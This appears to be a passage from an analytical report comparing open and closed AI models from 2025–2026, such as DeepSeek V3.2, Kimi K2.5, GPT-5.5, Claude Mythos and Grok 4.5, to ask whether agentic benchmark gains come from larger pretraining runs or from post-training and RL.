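There were about 85,000 agent tasks. Most involved web search or software, but 4,417, such as planning a trip under a budget, took place in 1,827 synthetic environments that another agent built, each with its own tools and a program to check the answer. DeepSeek tested the synthetic tasks separately by running RL on them alone, starting from a fine-tuned version of V3.2. The model improved substantially on three tool-use benchmarks. V3.2-Exp, whose agent RL had covered only search and code, showed no such improvement. RL for one kind of agent work therefore didn't carry over to another, which fits the result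 for R1-0528.

Longer thinking explains little of the 12.3 points, since V3.2 still scores 68.9% with its thinking mode off. Thinking matters more for other kinds of tool use. On MCP-Mark, which tests agents on services such as GitHub, V3.2 scores 38.0% with thinking and 26.5% without.

DeepSeek says V3.2's post-training budget was more than 10% of its pretraining cost, and that performance rose consistently as the RL budget grew. R1-Zero's RL took roughly 4% of V3's pretraining chip hours, so post-training's share has probably more than doubled, if DeepSeek measures cost in chip time. By the usual formula, the continued pretraining for V3.1 and V3.2 adds another 4 × 10^23 FLOP, about 12% of V3's original compute. The upgrade from V3 to V3.2 was publicly known mainly for its RL, but it included about as much continued pretraining as post-training, as a share of the original run.

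DeepSeek says V3.2 knows less about the world than the leading closed models because it was trained with less total compute. The company plans to fix this with more pretraining, so it doesn't treat post-training as a substitute for scale.

### Kimi: a second pretraining run in the same model

Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, and Moonshot pretrained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. Four months later Moonshot released K2 Thinking, which it trained to reason between tool calls. According to the announcement quoted in Willison (2025), *Kimi K2 Thinking*, Moonshot built the model "starting with Kimi K2". The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking*, lists the same size. Moonshot says the model can stay on course for 200 to 300 consecutive tool calls, while earlier models degraded after 30 to 50.

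K2 Thinking scored 13.8 points above K2 on SWE-bench Multilingual. The gain on SWE-bench Verified was smaller. K2 scored 65.8%, and Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* reports 71.3% for the newer model. Moonshot describes K2 Thinking as an effort in "test-time scaling", meaning more thinking tokens and tool calls for each task, so some of the improvement comes from inference compute. As with Composer 1.5, training taught the model how to use that compute.

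K2.5 followed in January 2026. It has the same number of active parameters and almost the same total, so someone comparing specifications would take it for another post-training upgrade. But Moonshot gave it what amounts to a second pretraining run. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5*, the announcement, says the model builds on K2 "with continued pretraining over approximately 15T mixed visual and text tokens". In FLOP, leaving out any extra cost of processing images, that comes to:

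- K2: 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3.0 × 10^24
- K2.5's continued pretraining: 6 × 32 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 2.9 × 10^24
- Total for K2.5: about 5.9 × 10^24

A cap of 5 × 10^24 FLOP would forbid K2.5 if regulators added the two runs together, but allow it if they counted each run separately. Cursor's Composer 2 and 2.5 started from K2.5, so they also build on both runs.

It is hard to tell how much the second run helped K2.5 as an agent. K2.5 scored 11.9 points above K2 Thinking. K2 Thinking had gained slightly more over K2, and Moonshot disclosed no extra pretraining for that step. The second run was also meant to train the model on images. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report, explains that Moonshot mixed images with text from early in pretraining, whereas developers usually add images near the end, and presents this as good for the model's abilities in both. A run of 15 trillion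 tokens of pure code might have affected coding differently, and K2.5's post-training was also new. The gain from K2 Thinking to K2.5 is therefore not evidence for either pretraining or post-training on its own.

Moonshot then moved to a bigger model. Kimi K3, which it released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, according to a reference in *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026).

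### GLM: same size, pretraining unknown

Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5 has 355 billion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. *GLM-4.5* (2025) reports 23 trillion training tokens and a score of 64.2% on SWE-bench Verified. GLM-4.6 came out two months later, and *Evaluating Generative Models as Interactive Emergent Representations of Human-Like Collaborative Behavior* (2026) lists it at 357 billion parameters, with 32 billion active. The 2-billion difference probably reflects a different way of counting. GLM-4.7's released weights have the same architecture.

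GLM-4.7 beat GLM-4.6 by 12.9 points on SWE-bench Multilingual, about the same as V3.2's gain over V3.2-Exp. Zhipu hasn't published token counts for either GLM model, so outsiders can't tell whether post-training alone produced the gain.

Zhipu may have trained GLM-4.5's base model further to make GLM-4.6. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report for the next model, says that GLM-4.5's base model went through general pretraining and then mid-training "for agentic and long-context capacity". Zhipu therefore already had a standard stage of next-token training aimed at agents, and could easily have repeated it for the upgrade. GLM-4.6 also accepts much longer inputs than GLM-4.5, and developers usually extend a model's context with continued pretraining, as DeepSeek did for V3.1. None of this proves that Zhipu did so. Zhipu, too, later built a larger model, GLM-5, which has 744 billion parameters,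 of which 40 billion are active.

### MiniMax: the smallest active model

MiniMax's M2 models have 230 billion parameters but use only 9.8 billion for each token, about a quarter as many as DeepSeek V3 uses. MiniMax pretrained them on 29.2 trillion tokens, which took about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly half of V3's total. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes one pretraining run and says that an agent-focused post-training pipeline then built most of the models' practical ability. This implies that M2, M2.5 and M2.7 share a base model, though MiniMax doesn't say so outright.

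The report also contains a hint of what fine-tuning alone can do. While choosing an attention mechanism, MiniMax fine-tuned a test model with M2's size and attention design, which scored 54.7% on SWE-bench Verified. The finished M2 scored 69.4% in DeepSeek's comparison. RL probably accounts for part of the 15-point difference, but the fine-tuning data and the harness may also have changed.

MiniMax reports gains of 11 to 33.8 points for M2.7 over M2 on all eleven benchmarks that it ran on every version. It attributes them to agent data, its RL system and what it calls self-evolution, in which the model debugs training runs and rewrites its own scaffold. The gains were generally largest on the kinds of task that MiniMax had added to the training data. Scores rose by 27.5 points on Toolathlon, which tests the use of many different tools, and by 26.6 on a machine-learning engineering benchmark.

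The 33.8-point gain on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions that take many web searches to answer, is less reliable than it looks. MiniMax took M2's score from a public page instead of rerunning the model, and M2.7's harness clears the search history whenever it fills 30% of the context window. DeepSeek found that a similar method raised V3.2's BrowseComp score from 51.4% to 67.6% with no change to the weights, so the harness could account for up to half of M2.7's gain.

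Self-evolution makes the causes harder to separate. MiniMax had M2.7 revise a programming scaffold over 100 rounds, and performance on MiniMax's internal tests rose by 30%. That improvement came from the software around the model, not from training.

The last upgrade, from M2.5 to M2.7, brought uneven changes, which suggests post-training on a fixed base. The score rose by 23.2 points on a financial modelling benchmark and by 13.2 on one where the agent writes a whole codebase. It rose by 0.8 on SWE-bench Pro, where M2.5 was already competitive, and fell by 3.4 on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad academic knowledge. MiniMax mixes general and reasoning tasks into its RL because training on agent tasks alone can make a model forget things. A larger pretraining run would probably have raised the knowledge score.

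Like the DeepSeek specialists' data, much of MiniMax's office and search data came from other models. MiniMax collected rollouts from a changing set of strong "teacher" models that it doesn't name. If any of them were larger than M2, counting only MiniMax's own compute would leave out part of what produced M2.7.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's reasoning models

Closed models are harder to assess because even their size is secret. An early example is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024 and replaced that October with a new model of the same name. Anthropic reported that the score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 33.4% to 49.0% at the same price and speed, which suggests that the size didn't change. But Anthropic didn't say whether the two models had the same base, and K2.5 shows that a developer can double a model's pretraining without changing its size.

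OpenAI reported 48.9% on SWE-bench Verified for o1, released in full in December 2024, and 69.1% for o3, released four months later. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, reported in 2025 that OpenAI built both models on GPT-4o. In a passage about scaling RL in its o3 announcement, OpenAI said that it had increased both training compute and inference-time reasoning by another order of magnitude. If SemiAnalysis is right, o3 gained about 20 points with roughly ten times as much RL on the same pretrained model.

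This reading has two problems. The tenfold increase in inference compute could explain some of the gain by itself. The two models also probably didn't start from identical weights, even if both descend from GPT-4o. OpenAI's documentation gives o1 the same knowledge cutoff as the original GPT-4o, October 2023, but gives o3 a cutoff of June 2024, so o3 must have been trained on newer text. OpenAI has not confirmed which base model either used.

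### Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6

Anthropic's Claude Opus has the steepest published gains under one name. METR estimated a 50% time horizon of 101 minutes for Opus 4 (released in May 2025), 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 (February 2026), a sevenfold increase in nine months.

The three figures don't come from quite the same method. METR published the first two in January 2026, in *Time Horizon 1.1*. In March it corrected its curve fitting, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. Only the 12-hour figure includes the correction. If the correction took the full 20% off Opus 4.5, its time horizon would be 256 minutes, and Opus 4.6's would be 2.8 times as long instead of 2.3. Comparing the published figures therefore understates recent progress, if anything. At 12 hours, METR's small number of long tasks is a bigger source of error than the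 difference in method.

Anthropic has not confirmed that these three Opus models share a base, and it has published neither their sizes nor their pretraining compute. Opus 4 cost $15 per million input tokens and Opus 4.5 cost $5, which suggests that something besides post-training changed. The cause could be a smaller model, more efficient chips or a lower profit margin. Opus 4.6 followed Opus 4.5 by less than three months, which makes a new pretraining run from scratch less likely for that step. Continued pretraining remains possible, since Moonshot fitted 15 trillion tokens of it into the six months between K2 and K2.5, and Anthropic has far more computing power. The Opus series therefore doesn't prove that RL alone produces better agents, because the base may also have changed.

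### Grading the evidence

The cases fall into three grades by what the developer has disclosed. "Same weights" means the versions start from one pretrained checkpoint. "Same size" means the parameter counts match, but the pretraining changed or the developer hasn't said whether it did. "Same name only" means even the size is unknown.

| Grade | Cases | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights | V3-0324 and R1-0528; Composer 1 and 1.5; Composer 2 and 2.5 | The developer says so |
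| Same weights, probably | V3.2-Exp and V3.2; K2 and K2 Thinking; M2, M2.5 and M2.7 | The developer implies it |
| Same size, different pretraining | V3, V3.1 and V3.2-Exp; K2 and K2.5 | Disclosed token counts |
| Same size, pretraining unknown | GLM-4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 | No token counts after GLM-4.5 |
| Same name only | Claude 3.5 Sonnet; Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6; o1 and o3 | Prices, cutoffs and press reports |

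On SWE-bench Multilingual, each Composer upgrade from the same pretrained weights gained 6 to 9 points, while V3.2 gained 12 to 14 over V3.2-Exp, as did K2 Thinking over K2. Post-training can therefore improve an agent about as much as a typical new release does, without changing the pretrained model. V3.1 made the largest single gain among the open models, 25 points over V3-0324, but it also had continued pretraining. V3.2-Exp's roughly unchanged score suggests that post-training produced most of V3.1's gain, but only DeepSeek could check this, by applying V3.1's post-training to the original V3 base.

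## When did a larger pretraining run produce a better agent?

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax made better agents without adding parameters. A comparable test of scale would give a smaller and a larger base model the same post-training, but no frontier developer has published one. Outsiders have only a handful of releases in which a developer built a bigger model and also changed other things. The first of these, GPT-4.5, was a poor agent for its size on most measures. Some of the strongest agents of 2026 came from larger models, but nobody outside the companies can tell how much of the improvement came from pretraining.

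### GPT-4.5: a large base and little RL

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, describing it as its largest model so far. It didn't publish the training compute, but Epoch AI notes that OpenAI used to raise compute about 100-fold with each whole version number, which would make a half step roughly tenfold. GPT-4.5 answered immediately, without the long reasoning that OpenAI had already trained o1 to write.

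The table gives the scores that OpenAI reported on SWE-bench Verified and its prices per million input tokens.

| Model | Base model | Reasoning RL | Score | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Smaller than GPT-4.5's | No | 30.7 | $2.50 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI's largest at the time | No | 38.0 | $75 |
| o3-mini (high effort) | Probably small, judging by price | Yes | 61.0 | $1.10 |
| GPT-5 | Probably smaller than GPT-4.5's | Yes | 74.9 | $1.25 |

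GPT-4.5 scored 7.3 points above GPT-4o and 23 points below o3-mini. It also scored below the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which got 49.0%. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI thought its model was worse at coding than Anthropic's, and that this was "a big disaster" for OpenAI.

GPT-4.5's ranking as an agent depends partly on the benchmark. The order was different on SWE-Lancer, which OpenAI built from paid freelance programming jobs. GPT-4.5 scored 32.6% on the coding tasks, GPT-4o 23.3% and o3-mini 10.8%. RL on reasoning problems may not have prepared o3-mini for freelance work, just as it did little for R1-0528's use of tools.

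GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are roughly three of the four models needed to test whether the gains from pretraining and RL add or multiply. GPT-4o has a smaller base and little RL, GPT-4.5 has a large base and little RL, and GPT-5 has a smaller base and a lot of RL. The fourth would combine GPT-4.5's base with GPT-5's RL, but OpenAI never released such a model. Without it, nobody can say whether the large base would have made the RL more effective.

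Defenders of scaling reply that GPT-4.5 improved about as much as past trends predicted. They describe the returns to pretraining as log-linear, meaning each tenfold increase in compute adds a similar amount of performance. In a post quoted by Transformer, Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, wrote that pretraining "isn't dead" and that reasoning has yet to reach the same log-linear stage.

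A rough calculation suggests that pretraining still improved agents in early 2025 but had become a more expensive way to do it than post-training. If GPT-4.5 used ten times as much compute as GPT-4o, that is 3.3 doublings, so each doubling added about 2.2 points. Composer 1.5 gained 1.4 to 2.1 points per doubling of RL, though on other benchmarks. Each doubling of RL cost far less because post-training still used so little compute.

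GPT-5 kept up with the earlier trend in time horizons without the usual growth in compute. Epoch AI calculated that GPT-5's 50% time horizon was 25 times GPT-4's, while GPT-4's had been 36 times GPT-3's. In METR's revised figures of January 2026, the horizon rises from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5, an increase of about 60-fold. This is good evidence that a large gain in agentic competence doesn't require a matching increase in pretraining.

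### Why OpenAI post-trained a smaller model

Epoch AI's claim that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 applies only to the final training run. OpenAI probably used more compute in total to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, because experiments take up much of the budget. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's spending on R&D compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and, based on projections, about $9 billion in 2025.

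For the final run, Epoch AI argues that post-training offered much better returns. It estimates that the new reasoning techniques could stand in for roughly ten times the pretraining. That doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't apply them to GPT-4.5 itself, and Epoch AI gives three reasons:

- RL requires the model to attempt a great many tasks, and each attempt costs more with a bigger model. So does each experiment to find a recipe that works.
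- Good RL tasks take time to design and collect, so OpenAI may not have had enough of them to use GPT-4.5's level of compute.
- Competitors were pressing. Anthropic's models were ahead at coding, and many people had expected a model called GPT-5 since late 2023. Epoch AI suspects that GPT-4.5 was itself an attempt at one.

A smaller model is also cheaper to run, but Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered, because OpenAI could have trained a small model to imitate a large one. All of this is outside inference that OpenAI has not confirmed.

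Estimates of OpenAI's chip supply are consistent with this account. GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to continue the pattern of 100-fold increases. Josh You told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that such a run would need at least 200,000. The run would have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, which You called "pretty irresponsible" for a company that also has to serve customers and run experiments.

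Two other very large models of 2025 had similar results. Transformer reports that Grok 4 had more pretraining than any earlier model but was not clearly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI makes the same point about Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University told Transformer that xAI had tried to "brute force" its way to a result while other companies improved their algorithms.

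Epoch AI also predicted that OpenAI's next flagship would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. It reasoned that when post-training uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, tripling it adds only 2% to the total, but once the two are equal, tripling post-training doubles the total. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months, which would take it from 1% to parity with pretraining in eight months. After that, a developer can't get more from post-training without a much larger compute budget. The prediction is about total compute, and Epoch AI acknowledges that the increase could go to RL instead of pretraining.

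### GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-5.5, codenamed Spud, in April 2026. The Next Web reported the release under the headline *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5*. If the headline is right, OpenAI made five releases, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, without pretraining a new base from scratch, though it may have continued pretraining an old one.

OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 82.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, up from 75.1% for GPT-5.4, and 58.6% on SWE-bench Pro, up from 57.7%. The Terminal-Bench gain is about the size of Composer 1.5's gain over Composer 1, which didn't need a new base model. The SWE-bench Pro gain is negligible, but that benchmark is a poor guide because it contains broken tasks.

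Raw scores may understate the improvement, because GPT-5.5 uses fewer tokens. In Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026), OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman calls it a "faster, sharper thinker for fewer tokens" compared with GPT-5.4. A better base model could reduce token use, since a model with more knowledge needs less reasoning to reach an answer. RL with a length penalty, like the one Cursor used for Composer 2, could also reduce it.

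OpenAI hasn't said whether GPT-5.5's new base model is larger than GPT-5.4's. The price suggests that it is, since GPT-5.5 costs $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, twice as much as GPT-5.4. But OpenAI says the two models produce tokens at the same speed, and a larger model would usually be slower unless it ran on better chips.

Even less is public about GPT-6 Astra, the model Epoch AI's prediction was about, which OpenAI began to roll out in September 2026. OpenAI does not appear to have published Astra's size or training compute, or said whether it uses a new base model. Astra's results therefore can't support either side of the argument about pretraining, however good they are.

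### Claude Mythos: a larger tier

Claude Mythos Preview is the most striking case for scale. In March 2026, Nolan (2026) quoted a draft blog post that Anthropic had accidentally left in a public data store (*Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*). The draft described a new tier of model that was expensive to run and "larger and more intelligent than our Opus models". Anthropic confirmed that it was testing a new model and called it a step change, but said the files were early drafts.

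Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. It reported that the model scored 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 53.4% for Opus 4.6, and 82.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 65.4%. These gains of 24 and 17 points are larger than those from the Composer, Kimi and DeepSeek upgrades that kept the same pretrained weights. Those upgrades mostly gained between 6 and 14 points on similar tests. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens, five times as much as Opus 4.6.

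Anthropic also compared its models on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a Forecasting AI Futures newsletter article, reports that growth rises from 15.7 points a year to 67.4, or 4.3-fold, if the trend line bends at Opus 4.6. If it bends one model earlier, at Opus 4.5, growth rises only 1.9-fold, so the estimate depends heavily on a single new model. The index also includes tests that don't involve agents.

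The article then converts the jump into a time horizon of 87 hours, up from about 12 for Opus 4.6, though its author stresses that the estimate is extremely uncertain. METR later measured a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Mythos Preview, but said that its current tasks can't give reliable values above 16 hours. Its result therefore neither confirms nor rules out the 87-hour estimate.

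Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom the article quotes, expects that Anthropic got most of the improvement from larger or better pretraining. He speculates that Mythos took about 10^27 FLOP to train, roughly 300 times DeepSeek-V3's pretraining. He inferred this from Anthropic's total compute, which limits how much the company could have used on one model but doesn't show how much it did use. If he's right, Anthropic reached 10^27 FLOP about a year before You expected anyone to.

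There are several objections to crediting scale. Forecasting AI Futures points out that 10^27 FLOP is roughly where the long-run trend in training compute would have put a model by then. On that view, Anthropic had caught up with the trend after some years of smaller models, and the jump may not repeat. Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to human research and says the details are too sensitive to publish. It was addressing whether its own AI had sped up the work, so the statement doesn't rule out a bigger model. But it does imply that Anthropic also found a better method. Anthropic also ran the index on a mix of internal and external benchmarks, which may favour its own models.

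Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, returned to the earlier trend. If a new post-training method had produced most of Mythos Preview's jump, Anthropic could presumably have used it on Opus 4.7 too. This favours size as the explanation, unless Anthropic had finished most of Opus 4.7's training before it found the method.

Later Claude models complicate the argument. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and described it in the same system card as Mythos 5, so the two probably belong to the same large tier. Claude Opus 5 followed in late July. The scores below come from SpaceXAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.6, which collects results from the organisations that run each benchmark. DeepSWE is a Datacurve benchmark, unrelated to Together AI's model of the same name.

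| Benchmark | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-SWE | 43.9 | 58.8 | 63.7 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 59.0 | 70.0 | 74.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 21.1 | 34.1 | 43.5 |
| FrontierCode v1.1 | 59.6 | 64.9 | 63.6 |
| SWE-Marathon v1.1 | 48.8 | 45.0 | 50.0 |

Fable 5 beat Opus 4.8 by 5 to 15 points on four of the five benchmarks, all except SWE-Marathon, which has the longest tasks. About six weeks later, Opus 5 beat Fable 5, also on four of the five. If Opus 5 is smaller than Fable 5, as the order of the tiers implies, a new generation of training more than made up for the difference in size. But Anthropic could have enlarged the Opus tier in the meantime. SpaceXAI also lists Fable 5's scores as "with fallback", which probably means a weaker model handled requests that Anthropic's safeguards blocked.

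### Grok 4.5: is it Cursor's from-scratch model?

Grok 4.5 should be an easier case, because Cursor trained both it and Composer 2.5, an agent whose base is public. Cursor announced its from-scratch model in May 2026. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model* reports that a co-founder said in June that the model was about the size of Opus and GPT, used ten to twenty times the compute of earlier Cursor models, and would ship within weeks. Grok 4.5 came out on 8 July.

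Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* says that Cursor trained the model jointly with SpaceXAI and that it is in a different "weight class" from Composer 2.5, but doesn't mention training from scratch or a tenfold increase. In an earlier post, Musk wrote that a Grok base model with 1.5 trillion parameters had finished training, with a lot of Cursor data added in "supplementary training", and that RL would start within days. SpaceXAI describes Grok 4.6, which extends Grok 4.5, as part of a "1.5T-scale model family".

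Grok 4.5 is almost certainly the model Cursor announced, since the partners, timing and size all match. The compute figure is less certain, because Cursor gave it before training finished and neither company has repeated it for the released model. If Kimi K2.5's 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP was 15% of Composer 2.5's total, the total was about 4 × 10^25, and ten times that is 4 × 10^26. This estimate could be far off, because Cursor may have measured the 15% in chip hours rather than FLOP.

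Compute grew much more than parameter count. Grok 4.5 has only about 1.4 times as many parameters as Kimi K2.5, so most of a tenfold increase in compute must have gone into more training tokens, more RL or a larger share of active parameters. Neither company has disclosed the split.

Cursor ran both of its models and GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual. For Terminal-Bench, the published scores come from two versions of the benchmark, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has a score on each:

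| Benchmark | Composer 2.5 | Grok 4.5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.8 | 78.0 | 77.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 69.3 | n/a | 82.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | n/a | 83.3 | 83.4 |

Grok 4.5 used roughly ten times the compute of Composer 2.5 but did no better on SWE-bench Multilingual. It scored 1.8 points lower, a difference of about five of the 300 tasks, so the two models are effectively level. Grok 4.5 still had room to improve, since SpaceXAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.5 lists Opus 4.8 at 84.4%. The larger model did much better on Terminal-Bench, which covers more varied command-line work. Grok 4.5 trailed GPT-5.5 by 0.1 points there, while Composer 2.5 trailed it by 13.4. The CursorBench results are inconclusive because Cursor accidentally included an earlier copy of its own codebase in Grok 4.5's training data.

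The most likely explanation is that Cursor built the two models for different purposes. Composer 2.5 specialises in coding. Cursor trained Grok 4.5 on a broader mix that included science and mathematics problems, research papers and office work, plus trillions of tokens recording how developers and agents use Cursor. If this is right, RL on a modest base can match a much larger training run in one narrow skill, and the larger run helps across a wider range of tasks. But the broader data might have produced some of that gain even without the extra compute.

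Differences in inference effort may also explain part of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, where Opus 4.8 solved 69.2% of the tasks and Grok 4.5 solved 64.7%. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.5* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 used about 16,000 output tokens per task, while Opus 4.8 at its maximum setting used 67,000.

### Grok 4.6 and 4.7: the same size, then a larger base

SpaceXAI and Cursor followed Grok 4.5 with two upgrades, one in the same size class and one on a larger base. They are the closest thing to a side-by-side comparison that a frontier developer has published.

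For Grok 4.6, released in August 2026, the companies ran a longer "supplemental" stage that amounted to continued pretraining, with model-written text on reasoning and technical subjects, engineering data and a better optimizer. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* adds that Grok 4.5 wrote new fine-tuning examples for it and that RL covered more kinds of work. For Grok 4.7, Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes "a new, larger base model" and a longer RL run that favours problems lasting many hours. Before the release, Musk said the model had 2.1 trillion parameters, according to The Standard's *SpaceXAI to launch Grok 4.7 model in 10 days to outpace rivals*.

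At the same effort setting, Grok 4.6 scored 11.9 points higher than Grok 4.5 on DeepSWE (65.9 to 54.0) without a larger base model. Grok 4.7, whose base model has 1.4 times the parameters, scored 5.8 points higher than Grok 4.6 (71.0 to 65.2 in Cursor's later table), about half the earlier gain. Points may be harder to gain at higher scores, and 1.4 times the parameters is a small increase, but these results don't suggest that the larger base model helped more than the changes in the earlier upgrade.

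Cursor's other comparisons overstate Grok 4.7's gains because they run it at extra-high effort and Grok 4.6 at high effort. On EEBench, a test of circuit design, Cursor's table shows a gain of 11 points, from 53.0 to 64.0. But Grok 4.6 scored 60.0 at extra-high effort, so the gain at equal effort is 4 points. The biggest improvement, from 20.3 to 37.6 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, also compares different effort levels. That benchmark consists of terminal work lasting several hours, which the longer RL run also emphasised.

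### What changed besides size

In every case, the developer also changed something else that could improve an agent, or didn't say whether it had. Prices are per million input tokens.

| Step | Size | Data | RL | Price | Inference effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 | Much larger | Not disclosed | No reasoning RL in either | $2.50 to $75 | No long reasoning in either |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | New base, size not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | $2.50 to $5 | Fewer tokens per task |
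| Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | Larger, according to a leaked draft | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | $5 to $25 | Not disclosed |
| Composer 2.5 to Grok 4.5 | 1.04T to about 1.5T | Broader, with Cursor usage data | Wider range of tasks, compute not disclosed | $0.50 to $2 | Settings not matched |
| Grok 4.6 to Grok 4.7 | About 1.5T to 2.1T | Not disclosed | Longer run, longer tasks | $2, unchanged | Mostly extra-high against high |

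Of the five cases, GPT-4.5 best isolates the effect of pretraining scale, because OpenAI scaled pretraining without adding reasoning RL. It also showed the smallest gain for the compute. The larger gains came where developers may have scaled pretraining and RL together. This could be because each increases the other's effect, or because RL caused most of the gains.

The last row shows that price can be a misleading guide to the size of closed models, although outsiders often use it that way. SpaceXAI charges the same for Grok 4.7 as for Grok 4.6, even though the base model grew by about 40%. Neither an unchanged price nor a higher one proves how two models compare in size.

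### What nobody can conclude without compute figures

Outsiders can estimate Kimi K2.5's pretraining compute because Moonshot published its active parameter count and number of training tokens. SpaceXAI has published only an approximate total parameter count for Grok 4.6, and Anthropic and OpenAI have published neither active parameter counts nor training token counts for Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5. Even for older models, estimates differ widely. Transformer notes that some people estimate Grok 4's compute at 10^27 FLOP and others closer to 10^26.

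An error of that size can double the estimated effect of pretraining scale. Suppose Opus 4.6 took 10^26 FLOP to train. If Mythos Preview took 10^27, its 24-point gain on SWE-bench Pro came from 3.3 doublings of compute, or about 7 points each. If it took 3 × 10^26, the same gain came from 1.6 doublings, or about 15 points each. The difference comes entirely from the guess about Mythos Preview's training compute.

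Both numbers also assume that the whole gain came from the additional pretraining. A developer that doubles its total compute could put all of the increase into RL, as Cursor nearly did with Composer 1.5, and an outsider who knew only the total would attribute the gain to pretraining scale. The split between pretraining, continued pretraining and RL is as important as the total, but no developer of a closed 2026 frontier model discussed here has published it. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether Mythos Preview would still have beaten Opus 4.6 so clearly with the same RL on an Opus-sized base, or which of these models a pretraining cap of 10^26 FLOP would have blocked.

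## Does post-training add agentic ability or draw out what pretraining supplied?

Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI changed several things at once between models, so their releases can't show what each stage of training contributed. Researchers can study the stages separately in smaller experiments, either by running a base model as an agent before post-training or by training many small models from scratch and varying one stage at a time. The small-model experiments are well controlled, but most of them use mathematics or chess problems and involve no tools, so their results apply to agents only by analogy.

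### Running base models as agents

Qin and colleagues, who work at Tencent and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, built a method called ASAP (Agent Scaffold Adaptation for Pretraining Evaluation) to measure how good an agent a base model already is. They change the scaffold and leave the weights alone:

1. The scaffold presents the task as a log, with reasoning in free text and tags around each command and its output.
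2. The log opens with the first three steps of another agent's attempt at the same task, taken from Kimi K2.5, GLM-5.2 or MiniMax M2.7. These steps mostly explore the codebase, and the researchers checked that they don't reveal the fix.
3. The base model writes the next thought and command. The scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the log, for up to 30 steps.
4. If the model submits without editing a file, or keeps repeating a command, the scaffold adds one short hint. If it does the same thing again, the attempt ends.

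Such details have a large effect on scores. On a sample of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the base model of Qwen3.5-35B solved 33.0% with this log format and 4.3% when the whole log was in JSON. Without the three borrowed steps, it solved 24.0%. A base model may therefore score low only because nobody has found the right way to prompt it. Scores obtained with the borrowed steps, however, are somewhat generous.

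The table gives the percentage of tasks that six base models solved in one attempt, averaged over eight runs. SWE-agent and OpenHands are two open scaffolds, and BrowseComp-Plus tests research on the web. In the model names, "A3B" means 3 billion active parameters.

| Base model | SWE-bench Verified, SWE-agent | SWE-bench Verified, OpenHands | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
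| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 7.1 | 4.7 | 12.5 | 14.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.4 | 4.0 | 13.8 | 17.4 |
| GLM-4.5 | 16.0 | 19.7 | 16.0 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.9 | 33.0 | 19.8 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34.2 | 39.2 | 26.7 | 26.3 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 37.7 | 37.5 | 25.8 | 29.4 |

The best of these base models are already decent agents. In 2025, Golubev and colleagues needed both fine-tuning and RL to bring a 72-billion-parameter model to 39.0% on SWE-bench Verified, though they didn't train it on another model's steps. Newer base models may also remember some of the fixes from public code. Qin and colleagues found that models almost never looked up answers online, but their check can't detect memorised answers.

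The 35B Qwen3.5 model beats the 9B by 6 to 12 points in every column, but it uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token, a third as many as the 9B. If Qwen's developers trained both on the same number of tokens, the 35B took about a third of the compute, and its lead would not support the view that more pretraining compute makes a better agent.

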